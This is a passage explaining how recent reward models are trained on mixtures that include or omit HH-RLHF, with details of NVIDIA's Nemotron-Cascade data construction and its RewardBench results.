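
Developers still train reward models on HH-RLHF, but usually in combination with other datasets. Ye and colleagues used a public mixture of eight datasets from the RLHFlow project. It has about 796,000 pairs, including 115,396 (14%) from the helpful subset of HH-RLHF and none from the harmless subset. PKU-SafeRLHF supplies 26,874 pairs about safety and helpfulness instead. Ye and colleagues don't explain why the harmless subset is missing, so its absence isn't evidence that anyone tested those pairs and found them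 unsuitable.

Some recent training mixtures leave out HH-RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, December 2025) describes a reward model that NVIDIA trained on 82,000 pairs, about half as many as HH-RLHF contains. Around 10,000 came from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3, both annotated by humans. The HelpSteer3 annotators rated each pair from −3 to 3 to show which reply was better and by how much, and NVIDIA dropped the pairs rated 0. The released HH-RLHF files don't contain such ratings.

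NVIDIA generated the remaining pairs. It had one model answer a slightly altered version of the prompt and used the well-written but off-topic reply as the rejected one. The chosen reply was a weaker model's answer to the real prompt. A reward model can't learn to rank these pairs by polish alone, because the rejected reply comes from the stronger model.

The paper gives no reason for leaving out HH-RLHF. Its largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, averaged 95% on RewardBench's four main sections, and the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 92%. The smaller models' ratings depended more on style. NVIDIA found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poorly aligned chatbots, but that the highest-scoring reward model didn't always produce the best chatbot.
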